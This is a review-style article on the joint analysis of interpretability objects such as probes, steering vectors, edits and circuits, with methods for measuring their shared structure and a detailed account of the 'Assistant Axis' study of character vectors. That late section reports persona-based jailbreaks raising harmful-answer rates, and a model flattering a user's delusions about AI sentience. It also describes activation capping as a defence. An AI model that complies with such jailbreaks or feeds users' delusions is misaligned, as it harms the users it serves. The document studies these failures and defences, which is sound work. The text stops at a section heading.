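# Joint analysis of many probes, steering vectors, edits and circuits: what their shared structure shows

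## What is being compared, and why compare many at once

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by examining what happens inside it. Interpretability research on language models has produced small mathematical objects such as a vector that tracks whether a text is happy, a weight change that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, and a list of the components a model needs for one grammatical task. Researchers usually make these objects one at a time. In joint analysis, they take a whole family of objects of one kind, produced by a single procedure for many concepts or tasks, and check whether a few directions or parts account for all of them. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers on controlling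 models through their internal representations and listed handling several concepts at once among the open challenges.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes on a particular text. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the activations include one running vector h at each token position, and every layer adds to it:

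h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a two-layer network that works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is just the sum of the token's starting vector and whatever the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns it into probabilities for the next token.

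The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in big ones, but different pieces of information still have to share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues count that, halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If we rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. A single entry of a vector therefore means little by itself, and it makes more sense to compare directions and subspaces. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by combining some given directions.

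### Objects that read or change activations

A linear probe predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. Its score is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. To make a probe for "happy", a researcher records h on texts labeled happy or not happy, then fits w and b so that the happy texts score high.

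A difference-in-means vector is the mean of h over texts with the concept minus the mean of h over texts without it, so it needs no fitting. For *AXBENCH*, a benchmark built on lists of 500 concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) computed each of these vectors from only 144 examples, half with the concept and half without.

Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. At a chosen layer, h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength, and the model continues from the altered activations. Any v used this way is a steering vector. Wu and colleagues use the same difference-in-means vector to detect a concept, with h·v, and to induce it, by adding αv. A "concept vector" is a direction for one concept, whether it is used to detect the concept or induce it.

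Yao, Li and Liu (2026), however, point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even though they have the same number of entries. If a change of units makes one activation coordinate ten times larger, a steering vector's entry there must grow tenfold to have the same effect, while a probe's weight there must shrink tenfold to give the same score. The angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on the units, so a family that mixes the two is suspect.

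A relation decoder represents a relation rather than a property, using a matrix and a constant vector to map the model's vector for a subject (France) to its vector for a related object (Paris).

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) yield thousands of directions at once, without labels. An encoder turns h into a long list z that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds h as approximately b + Dz. Each column of D is a direction, which researchers call a feature. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty that keeps z sparse. The best-known feature is one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model wrote more about the bridge. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses that this training rewards reconstruction and sparsity,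 not recovery of the model's own units. One concept may split across several features, and a specialised feature may carry part of a broader one. An SAE therefore provides many features without showing how they relate to each other.

### Objects made of weights and components

A knowledge edit changes the weights so as to replace one fact. The standard example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. They treat the second matrix W of a middle-layer MLP as a store that returns a value vector when it receives a key vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they

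- take as the key the activation inside the MLP at the last token of "Space Needle", averaging over texts with different random openings;
- search for a value vector that, as the MLP's output at that token, makes the model predict "Paris";
- replace W with W + r uᵀ, a column vector times a row vector.

The vector u is the key after a correction that limits the damage to other stored facts, and r is proportional to the gap between the new value and the value W currently returns for the key. The edited matrix returns exactly the new value for the original key. The edit has rank one because every column of r uᵀ is a multiple of r, so two vectors specify the whole edit, however large W is.

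An adapter has the same form but can have a higher rank. In *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), fine-tuning keeps the original matrix W₀ frozen and learns only an addition BA, where the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough, where the full rank is 12,288. At rank four, the file for one task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred such adapters take up only 3.5 gigabytes, so large families of them are easy to obtain.

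Unlike the other objects being compared, a circuit is a set of parts and has no direction. The model can be treated as a graph whose nodes are attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) and MLP blocks, with an edge wherever the output of one can reach another through the residual stream. A circuit is a small subgraph responsible for one behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small identifies who receives the drink in a sentence where John gives one to Mary, with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the usual tests as necessity (performance falls when one removes the circuit) and sufficiency (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour). Comparing two circuits means counting the components they share.

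### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on vectors relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) separate three claims about linear representation: that the differences between paired words (king and queen, man and woman) all lie along one line, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept while leaving others alone. They prove that the three fit together under a suitable geometry. The proof covers only the last layer, though, and Lee and colleagues note that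 probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers.

The hypothesis also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, every feature a network uses is a direction. This is false, because some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. In the weak form, only some features are directions, so no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues would prefer that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, and state whether it concerns what can be read from the activations or what the model goes on to use. They show why the feature matters with a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy for black versus white discs, but 99% for "my disc" versus "your disc".

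Even a claim that passes all these checks concerns one concept. The hypothesis leaves the relations between directions almost entirely open and provides no way to measure them. A model's output probabilities depend on dot products between a context vector and the vectors for possible next words. Park and colleagues observe that multiplying all the word vectors by any invertible matrix, and adjusting the context vectors to compensate, leaves every probability unchanged but can change the angles between concepts. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that the cosine between two concept vectors (the usual measure of similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions) is meaningful. Their remedy is to choose a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, are at right angles. *On the Origins of Linear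 Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ordinary cosines still sometimes track meaning reasonably well, and calls this surprising.

Right angles are weak evidence in any case, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. They cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so steering one also moves the others.

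### Happy, joyful and afraid

This example uses three difference-in-means vectors, for "happy", "joyful" and "afraid". For simplicity, the residual stream here has three coordinates, each with a clear meaning, and the numbers are invented.

| Vector | Emotional text of any kind | Pleasant (+) or unpleasant (−) | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| joyful | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| afraid | 3 | −2 | 0 |

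A researcher who has only the "happy" vector can detect happy text and steer with it, but can't tell from the vector alone that its largest part isn't specific to happiness. In a real model, the 3 and the 2 are mixed into thousands of unlabelled entries. Steering with "happy" would make the text more emotional as well as more pleasant, and the researcher would attribute both effects to happiness.

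Comparing all three vectors at once reveals the component they share. "Happy" and "afraid" have a cosine of 0.38, which makes them look mildly alike. After centering, which means subtracting the family's average from each vector, the cosine drops to −0.98. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since three centered vectors must sum to zero. A shared component can also come from how researchers built the vectors rather than from the model. For example, Wu and colleagues reused one set of negative examples for every concept to save money, so each of their difference-in-means vectors has the same quantity subtracted from it.

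The comparison also gives evidence about which concepts share directions and how many independent directions there are. "Happy" and "joyful" have a cosine of 0.99. The three vectors need three directions only because of the 0.5 in the "joyful" row, which may reflect a real shade of meaning or an accident of the sampled texts. Three vectors are too few to tell. Fitting them into three directions is also uninformative, because three vectors can never need more than that, even in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. If 300 emotion vectors lay close to a ten-dimensional subspace, that would call for an explanation. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) estimated an even larger set, with vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that files words under broader words.

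Such comparisons predate the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The pattern was less consistent than it first appeared. GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one, as Lee and colleagues recount. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) did on a small scale what joint analysis does now. To remove gender stereotypes from 300-dimensional embeddings, they needed to find a gender direction. They could not rely on a single word pair because the differences between pairs were not parallel. Some words have other meanings ("man" is also a verb, and one can "grandfather" a regulation), and each pair brings its own stereotypes.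 So they took ten differences, including she − he, mother − father and Mary − John, and computed the principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction explained most of the variance. For ten random vectors, the variance fell off much more gradually from one component to the next, which suggests that the dominant direction was not just an effect of using so few vectors.

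Present-day families are larger and come from models that are far harder to understand. When a family turns out to need few directions or parts, researchers interpret the result in five ways. First, a few axes may organise the model's concepts, so that "happy" and "afraid" are positions on scales such as pleasantness. Second, the members may combine reusable parts, each found in some members but not others. Third, general and specific directions may coexist, such as one direction for emotion in general and others for only fear or only joy. Fourth, the structure may come from the training text, where the words for these concepts already occur together in regular patterns. Fifth, many different vectors may have the same effect on the model's behaviour, whether or not they point the same way.

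## Methods for finding shared structure in a family

Most joint analyses rely on a few steps of linear algebra that run in seconds on a laptop. The hard part is deciding what to subtract from the vectors beforehand and what to compare the result with afterward.

### From a stack of vectors to a few numbers

The first step is to write the family's n vectors, each with d entries, as the rows of an n × d matrix. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the next steps for a family of "tool vectors" in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. Each tool vector is the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over two or three requests that call for one tool, such as a weather service.

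1. Subtract the average of all n rows from each row. Call the result C.
2. Apply the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors C as U S Wᵀ. The columns of W are unit directions at right angles to each other, and these are the principal components. S is diagonal and holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … . Row i of U S lists the coordinates of vector i along the components.
3. Divide each squared singular value by the sum of them all:

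share of variance on component k = s_k² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

PC1 is the component with the largest share, PC2 the one with the second largest, and so on.

Researchers usually summarize the list of shares with one number. One choice is the smallest k for which the first k shares add up to at least 70%. Using this measure, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that they needed 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, for families of 377 to 463 vectors that represent characters a model can play. Wu and colleagues used a threshold of 90%. Both thresholds are arbitrary, and counts made at different thresholds can't be compared.

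The participation ratio (PR) does without a threshold. With λ_k = s_k²,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If D of the λ's are equal and the rest are zero, PR equals D. Adding one tiny λ would raise the number of nonzero λ's by one but barely change PR. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) report that the largest components, taken up to a count of PR, typically hold 70–80% of the variance.

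The ratio also depends on how many vectors went in. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for this:

1 / measured PR ≈ 1/n + 1/(number of recorded dimensions) + 1 / true PR

The middle term matters for brain recordings, which include only some of the neurons, but it drops out for a language model because every entry of the activations is available. A family of 171 vectors with a true PR of 20 would then have a measured PR of about 18, a harmless error, but a true PR of 100 would be measured as about 63. The bias arises because the usual formula multiplies some entries of the matrix by themselves. Chun and colleagues propose a corrected estimator that leaves those products out.

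Noise makes a family look higher-dimensional than it is, because each vector is an average over a limited number of texts and its sampling error points in every direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) corrects for this by splitting the texts into two halves, building the family once from each half, and computing the participation ratio (PR) from the covariance between the two versions, in which independent errors average out. The correction can be large. In that work, the variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 between random seeds, so a difference in PR between two models may be due entirely to a difference in noise.

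### What centering removes

Four invented vectors show why the first step matters so much: v₁ = (10, 1, 0), v₂ = (10, −1, 0), v₃ = (10, 0, 1) and v₄ = (10, 0, −1). Each has a squared length of 101, and the first axis accounts for 400 of the total of 404. The average vector is (10, 0, 0).

| | Before centering | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared length on the three axes | 99%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 0%, 50%, 50% |
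| Participation ratio | 1.02 | 2 |
| Cosine of v₁ and v₂ | 0.98 | −1 |
| Cosine of v₁ and v₃ | 0.99 | 0 |

Centering shows that the four members differ along two independent axes and that v₁ and v₂ are opposites. Someone who skipped this step would report a family with one dimension and four nearly identical members.

Real families can be just as lopsided, with vectors that point in similar directions. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, compared five ways of building vectors for mathematical concepts such as "ring" and "metric space". The most common method in steering research subtracts the mean activation on a single baseline corpus. Vectors made this way had a reported mean cosine of 0.68 to 0.84 with each other, though the highest value in the paper's table is 0.82. After centering, the mean cosine was 0.00.

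The zero by itself proves little, because centering guarantees it. When n vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average cosine has to be −1/(n − 1), which is −0.007 for the 136 concepts in this comparison. The better evidence is that the centered vectors also did their job better. Gangloff measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

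| How the vectors were built | Mean cosine | AUC, texts on the concept against other texts | AUC, parent concept against unrelated concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus non-mathematical texts | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Minus generic mathematics | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Same, with a "mathematics" direction removed | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Same, with the top 10 principal components of the texts removed | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
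| Centered | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The last column concerns pairs such as "field" and its parent "ring" (every field is a ring). Texts about a concept should score higher on its parent's vector than on an unrelated concept's vector. Scores are scaled so that texts about a vector's own concept score 1. With the non-mathematical baseline, texts scored 0.98 on the parent's vector and 0.91 on the unrelated one. After centering, they scored 0.76 and −0.03. The baseline scores were close because all the uncentered vectors shared a large component that amounted to "this is mathematics".

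If every vector is a concept mean minus the same baseline, centering also makes the choice of baseline irrelevant, because subtracting the family average cancels it. In *AXBENCH*, this removes the contribution of the shared negative examples.

A centered vector describes a concept only relative to the rest of its family. In a family of emotion vectors, centering removes whatever all emotional text has in common, which may be a real and useful direction. Researchers who want to study that direction have to keep the average vector and analyze it separately.

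Raw activations need centering even more than difference vectors do, because they tend to lie in a narrow cone (anisotropy). *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of about 0.75 between two random activations of the same kind (both text or both image) in the middle layers of one model. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports 0.99 in some language models. Taking the difference of two means removes this particular offset, since both means contain it.

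### Clusters and similarity matrices

Principal components describe a family by axes, but groups are sometimes a better description. To find groups, researchers use the n × n table of cosines between members. One common method starts with each vector in its own group, merges the two groups with the highest average cosine, and repeats until one group is left. The order of the merges gives a tree, and cutting the tree at some height gives clusters. For the four uncentered vectors above, the merges would depend only on the difference between cosines of 0.98 and 0.99, which is meaningless.

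A clustering algorithm always returns clusters, even for vectors spread evenly along a line, so the groups are trustworthy only if they reappear when the researcher rebuilds the vectors from different texts. Clustering and principal component analysis are not well suited to finding parts that only some members share. To find those parts, researchers use tensor networks, cross-evaluation (testing one member on another member's task) or sparse autoencoders trained on the vectors themselves.

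Researchers can also use the table of cosines to compare families from two different models. The vectors can't be compared directly, because one model may have 2,048 dimensions and the other 4,096, and even at equal size the axes don't correspond. But if both families cover the same concepts, their tables have the same rows and columns, so researchers can take the entries below the diagonal of each table and compute the Spearman correlation ρ between the two lists. This correlation depends only on the rank order of the values. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes a version of this method for individual attention heads, under the name representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience. In that version, the second table records which pairs of prompts illustrate the same concept.

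Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, applied the method to 21 emotions in twelve models, so each correlation covered 210 pairs of emotions. Across five model families, ρ was between 0.74 and 0.92. The base version of Gemma-3 1B, from a sixth family, correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model. Its activations were so anisotropic (0.997 out of a maximum of 1) that Jeong treats this figure as unreliable rather than as a sign that the model organises emotions differently. Linearly rescaling the cosines would not help, because it preserves their order and therefore ρ. Jeong recommends reporting the anisotropy alongside every such correlation.

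The 210 pairs involve only 21 concepts, so they are far from independent, and the textbook significance threshold for ρ with 210 data points is too lenient. The usual solution is to shuffle the concept names in one of the two families, recompute ρ, and repeat this many times to see how high it gets by chance. Shuffling breaks the correspondence between the two tables but keeps the internal structure of each.

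Shuffling is even more important for other similarity scores, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score that runs from 0 to 1, is well above zero even for two unrelated sets of vectors when there are many dimensions and few samples. The chance level grows roughly as d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples, so wide models can score as more alike than narrow ones without sharing more structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) relates the chance level more precisely to the participation ratio of each layer, and shows that a debiased version of CKA has a baseline of zero.

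Gröger and colleagues also object to a habit of searching all pairs of layers and reporting the best match, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Their correction repeats the whole search inside each shuffle. With K shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

A well-known earlier result was that the representations of different networks converge as the networks grow. After the correction, most of this convergence disappeared for measures of global structure such as CKA, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

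### Removing directions one at a time

Principal components rank directions by how much the vectors vary along them. Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020 as a way to remove information such as gender from word vectors, ranks directions by how well a probe can read a given property from them. To find all the directions that reveal whether a text is happy, one would

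- fit a linear probe w for "happy" on the activations h;
- replace every h by h − (w·h / w·w) w, which sets its coordinate along w to zero, so that the probe now gives all texts the same score;
- fit a new probe to what is left, and continue until no probe beats chance on texts held out from the fitting.

Each round trains a linear probe with weights w and projects the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors h for which w·h is zero. The number of rounds before a new probe fails is a rough count of the directions from which a probe can read the property. To test for overlap within a family, one can remove the directions for "happy" and check whether a probe for "joyful" still works.

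The held-out texts are essential because, with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred texts, a linear probe can almost always fit its training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The count also has the problem with units that Yao and colleagues pointed out, because the second step treats the probe as if it were a direction in activation space. Finally, being able to detect a property after ten rounds does not show that the model uses ten separate representations of it.

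Holmström and colleagues ran a related experiment that removes directions all at once. At each layer, they split activation space into the leading components, which held 98% of the variance, and the remainder, then trained probes on each part to identify which of ten languages a text was in. At some layers of several models, including the larger BLOOM models and Qwen3, the leading part had only two dimensions, and probes on it performed at chance. Probes on the remainder reached 96–99% accuracy with only 2% of the variance, so a method that keeps only the leading components would have discarded the information that identified the language.

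### Null baselines

Any set of vectors has a first principal component, so a researcher needs to know how large PC1 would be if the family had no structure. Bolukbasi and colleagues answered this for their gender direction by drawing ten random vectors. For larger families there is a formula. If the entries of an n × d matrix are independent normal random numbers, the largest squared singular value is about (√n + √d)², and all of them together sum to about nd. Dividing one by the other gives

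share of PC1 ≈ (1 + √(n/d))² / n

For 171 independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the first principal component explains about 0.85% of the variance, and the participation ratio is about 164. In almost any real family, the first component explains much more of the variance and the participation ratio is much lower.

They are too easy to beat, though, because real activations don't spread evenly over their dimensions. Suppose a researcher sorts texts into groups at random and averages the activations in each group. The averages scatter around the overall mean in the same shape as the activations, only more tightly. If one direction holds half the variance of the activations, PC1 will also hold about half the variance of this family, far more than 0.85%, even though the groups are random.

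A better test shuffles the concept labels among the texts, rebuilds all n vectors by the original procedure, and reruns the SVD, preferably repeating the whole process hundreds of times. This removes the link between text and concept but preserves the geometry of the activations and the number of texts per concept. Comparing the squared singular values as well as their shares is useful because vectors built from shuffled labels are usually much shorter than real ones.

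The tool vectors of Wu and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can matter. For 200 tools in Gemma 3 4B, 36 components held 90% of the variance, against 167 for random points. However, all the requests came after the same long prompt listing the 200 tools. When they kept the prompt but replaced the requests with questions on 200 unrelated topics, 39 components held 90% of the variance, so nearly all of the apparent compression came with the prompt. In three other models, the tool vectors took 80, 72 and 84 components and the control topics took 52, 83 and 11, so the tool vectors took fewer components than the controls in one model and more in two. This control changes the content rather than shuffling labels, but the choice of baseline matters for both kinds of control.

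In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured what different baselines contain, using a single steering vector rather than a family. The vector came from 128 pairs of answers and made Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users' false claims. They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds, scaling each vector to change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

| Comparison vectors | Typical size of cosine with the real vector (standard deviation) | Effect that 5% of them exceed (real vector: 4.23) | Number that beat the real vector |
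|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random directions within the top 8 principal components of the activations | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Same pairs, with the order within each pair flipped at random | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Beating random directions shows only that the vector is better than a direction unrelated to the task. The flipped pairs are a much harder test, and the real vector did not pass it by the strict standard that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

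They also warn that vectors made from flipped pairs can still resemble the real one. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with it, and the four that outperformed it all had cosines above 0.80. If the individual differences lie largely along one line, flipping some of them leaves a shorter vector along the same line, and scaling it back up restores much of the original. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the number of pairs cancels out of the calculation. So a real vector may fail to beat a relabelled baseline because the baseline still contains the concept. Luo and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting how closely the comparison vectors align with the real ones.

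Shuffling the labels also can't separate a concept from the vocabulary of the texts about it, because it destroys both. To separate the two, Gangloff rebuilt every vector from word counts alone and ran the same analyses on the rebuilt vectors.

The number of vectors also limits how many dimensions a family can span, regardless of the model. Centered vectors sum to zero, so n of them span at most n − 1 dimensions, which is 14 for 15 tools. Wu and colleagues needed 10 or 11 components to explain 90% of the variance, while random points needed 13. A difference of two or three components is little evidence of shared structure.

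### Variance, function and membership

Everything so far, apart from the steering results, concerns shared variance, meaning how the vectors of a family lie relative to each other. The directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to the model, as the language probes of Holmström and colleagues show. In a milder case, the components that held 70% of the variance among the character vectors of Lu and colleagues accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in the activations during ordinary chat.

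Two vectors share a function if they change the model's behavior in the same way, which only an intervention can establish. Wu and colleagues therefore added the difference between two tool vectors to the activations. In eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of the pairs they tried.

Variance and function are often correlated. Among the vectors that Luo and colleagues made by flipping pairs, the cosine with the real vector closely predicted the size of the effect (ρ = 0.94), but they tested only one behavior in one model and held the disturbance constant. Zeng and colleagues studied models that generate both text and images. For each concept, such as happy versus sad, they built one vector from text and one from images. The cosine between the two only moderately predicted how much of the steering effect carried over from one medium to the other (ρ = 0.38). In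 the model Emu3.5, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular for every concept except color, yet the text vectors steered images as well as the image vectors did, partly because the image vectors were weak. Some researchers use a Mahalanobis cosine, which accounts for the spread of the activations, in the hope that it will match function more closely.

Principal components also depend on which concepts are included in the family, as much as on the model. Adding a second copy of v₁ and v₂ to the four vectors in the example changes the split between the two axes from 50–50 to 67–33, although no vector has changed. A list of emotions with thirty words for fear and two for joy will have the same effect on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues saw this with 500 tools in Gemma 3 4B. It took 57 components to explain 90% of the variance when they drew the tools evenly from 49 subject areas, but 30 when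 they favored tools whose names began differently.

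## The view that a few axes organise a family: vectors for characters

A chatbot can play a seemingly endless range of characters, such as a pirate, a tax consultant or a swarm of bees. Some researchers think these characters differ along only a few axes, so that a character's position on each axis describes it fairly well. They think the main axis measures distance from the helpful assistant that the model plays by default.

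Lu and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view, based on how chatbots are trained. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, including what pirates and consultants will say next, so it needs some representation of such characters. In post-training, developers teach it to speak as one character, the Assistant. If characters already lay along shared axes, post-training only had to move the model to one position on those axes, and a conversation could move it away again.

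### The Assistant Axis

They built a list of 275 roles, from "editor" and "gamer" to "oracle" and "hive", by going back and forth with the language model Claude Sonnet 4. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined them with 240 questions (one asks for views on people who take credit for others' work) to get 1,200 responses per role from each of three models. Another language model then judged whether each response was full role-play, partial role-play in which the model still identified as an AI, or no role-play at all.

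Lu and colleagues discarded the responses without role-play and averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest. They averaged full and partial role-play separately and required at least ten responses for each average. One role could therefore produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", so the 275 roles yielded as many as 463 vectors. They repeated the procedure with 240 character traits, subtracting the average for prompts that discouraged a trait from the average for prompts that encouraged it.

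| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components for 70% of their variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Components for 70% of the variance of the trait vectors | 4 | 4 | 7 |

In all three models, PC1 of the role vectors had evaluators, analysts and consultants toward one end and bards, ghosts and bohemians toward the other. Lu and colleagues compared models of different sizes by computing every role vector's cosine similarity with a component in each model, then correlating these values across models.

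| Component | Qwen with Llama | Gemma with either |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| PC2 | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| PC3 | 0.56 | close to zero |

PC2 runs from collective beings ("swarm", "hive") to individuals ("teenager", "amateur") in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma it runs from informal roles such as "bartender" to systematic ones such as "theorist". So the three models clearly share one axis, and two of them share a second. The trait vectors are more consistent across models, with correlations of at least 0.70 for each of the first three components. Their PC1 runs from "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter".

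To locate the Assistant among the roles, Lu and colleagues collected another set of responses to the same questions, with the model answering as itself, and projected the average onto the components. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles, the Assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of PC1 and 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of the next nine components, so of these ten it was extreme only on PC1.

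They then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as a contrast vector:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the full role-play vectors

The contrast vector's cosine with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. At a cosine of 0.71, half of the vector's squared length lies along PC1 and half lies elsewhere, so the two directions are similar but not identical. Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector because PC1 may mean something else in another model, as they had already found in Llama 3.1 70B, where the default Assistant did not fall at either end of PC1. The contrast vector avoids this problem in practice, but the exception still counts against the theory, because a contrast with the Assistant exists in any model, whether or not it is the main way that characters vary.

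### Steering, drift and capping

To test whether the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally play while still saying they are AIs. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as AIs. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the lab that developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to give itself nonhuman names. Strong steering tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose.

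Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that assign the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. These produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Steering toward the Assistant significantly lowered the rate, mostly by making the models give harmless answers rather than refuse.

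The axis also tracks what Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had language models play human users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and mostly did so in those about writing, but they moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message predicted the next response's position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect) but barely predicted the change in position from the previous response (R² of 0.10). These results are consistent with models slipping out of character, but also with an axis that partly measures subject and tone, so that emotional text scores lower than code even if the character hasn't changed.

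Lu and colleagues tested Qwen with 2,750 opening turns, each with a role to play, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Openings further from the Assistant on the axis tended to be followed by harmful answers more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon's answers were more harmful, so distance indicates little about which other character the model has adopted.

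Activation capping turns the axis into a safeguard. With v as the axis scaled to length one and τ as a threshold, the update is

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If the threshold τ is 5 and the projection v·h is 3, the update adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. Capping one layer did too little, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections over 912,000 responses. The average default response also lies near this value, so the cap presumably alters many ordinary answers slightly.

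Capping cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That figure is probably a little optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests. Anthropic, where some of the authors work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Lu and colleagues also replayed a few troubling conversations with capping. In one, Qwen had originally assured a user with growing delusions about AI sentience that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and gently steered the user toward healthier behavior.

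Capping along PC1 instead reduced harmful responses less in both models. So the direction along which characters vary most was not the best one for controlling the model, even though the two directions are similar.

Some changes also show up on the axis without depending on it. *Social Priors* (2026) describes four versions of Qwen3-32B, each fine-tuned to have different expectations about the social world. All four moved away from the Assistant end, and the antisocial version moved furthest. But capping with the settings Lu and colleagues had released did not affect how strongly the models endorsed the social world they were trained to expect, so the drift seems to have been a side effect.

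### How much of the axis comes from the construction

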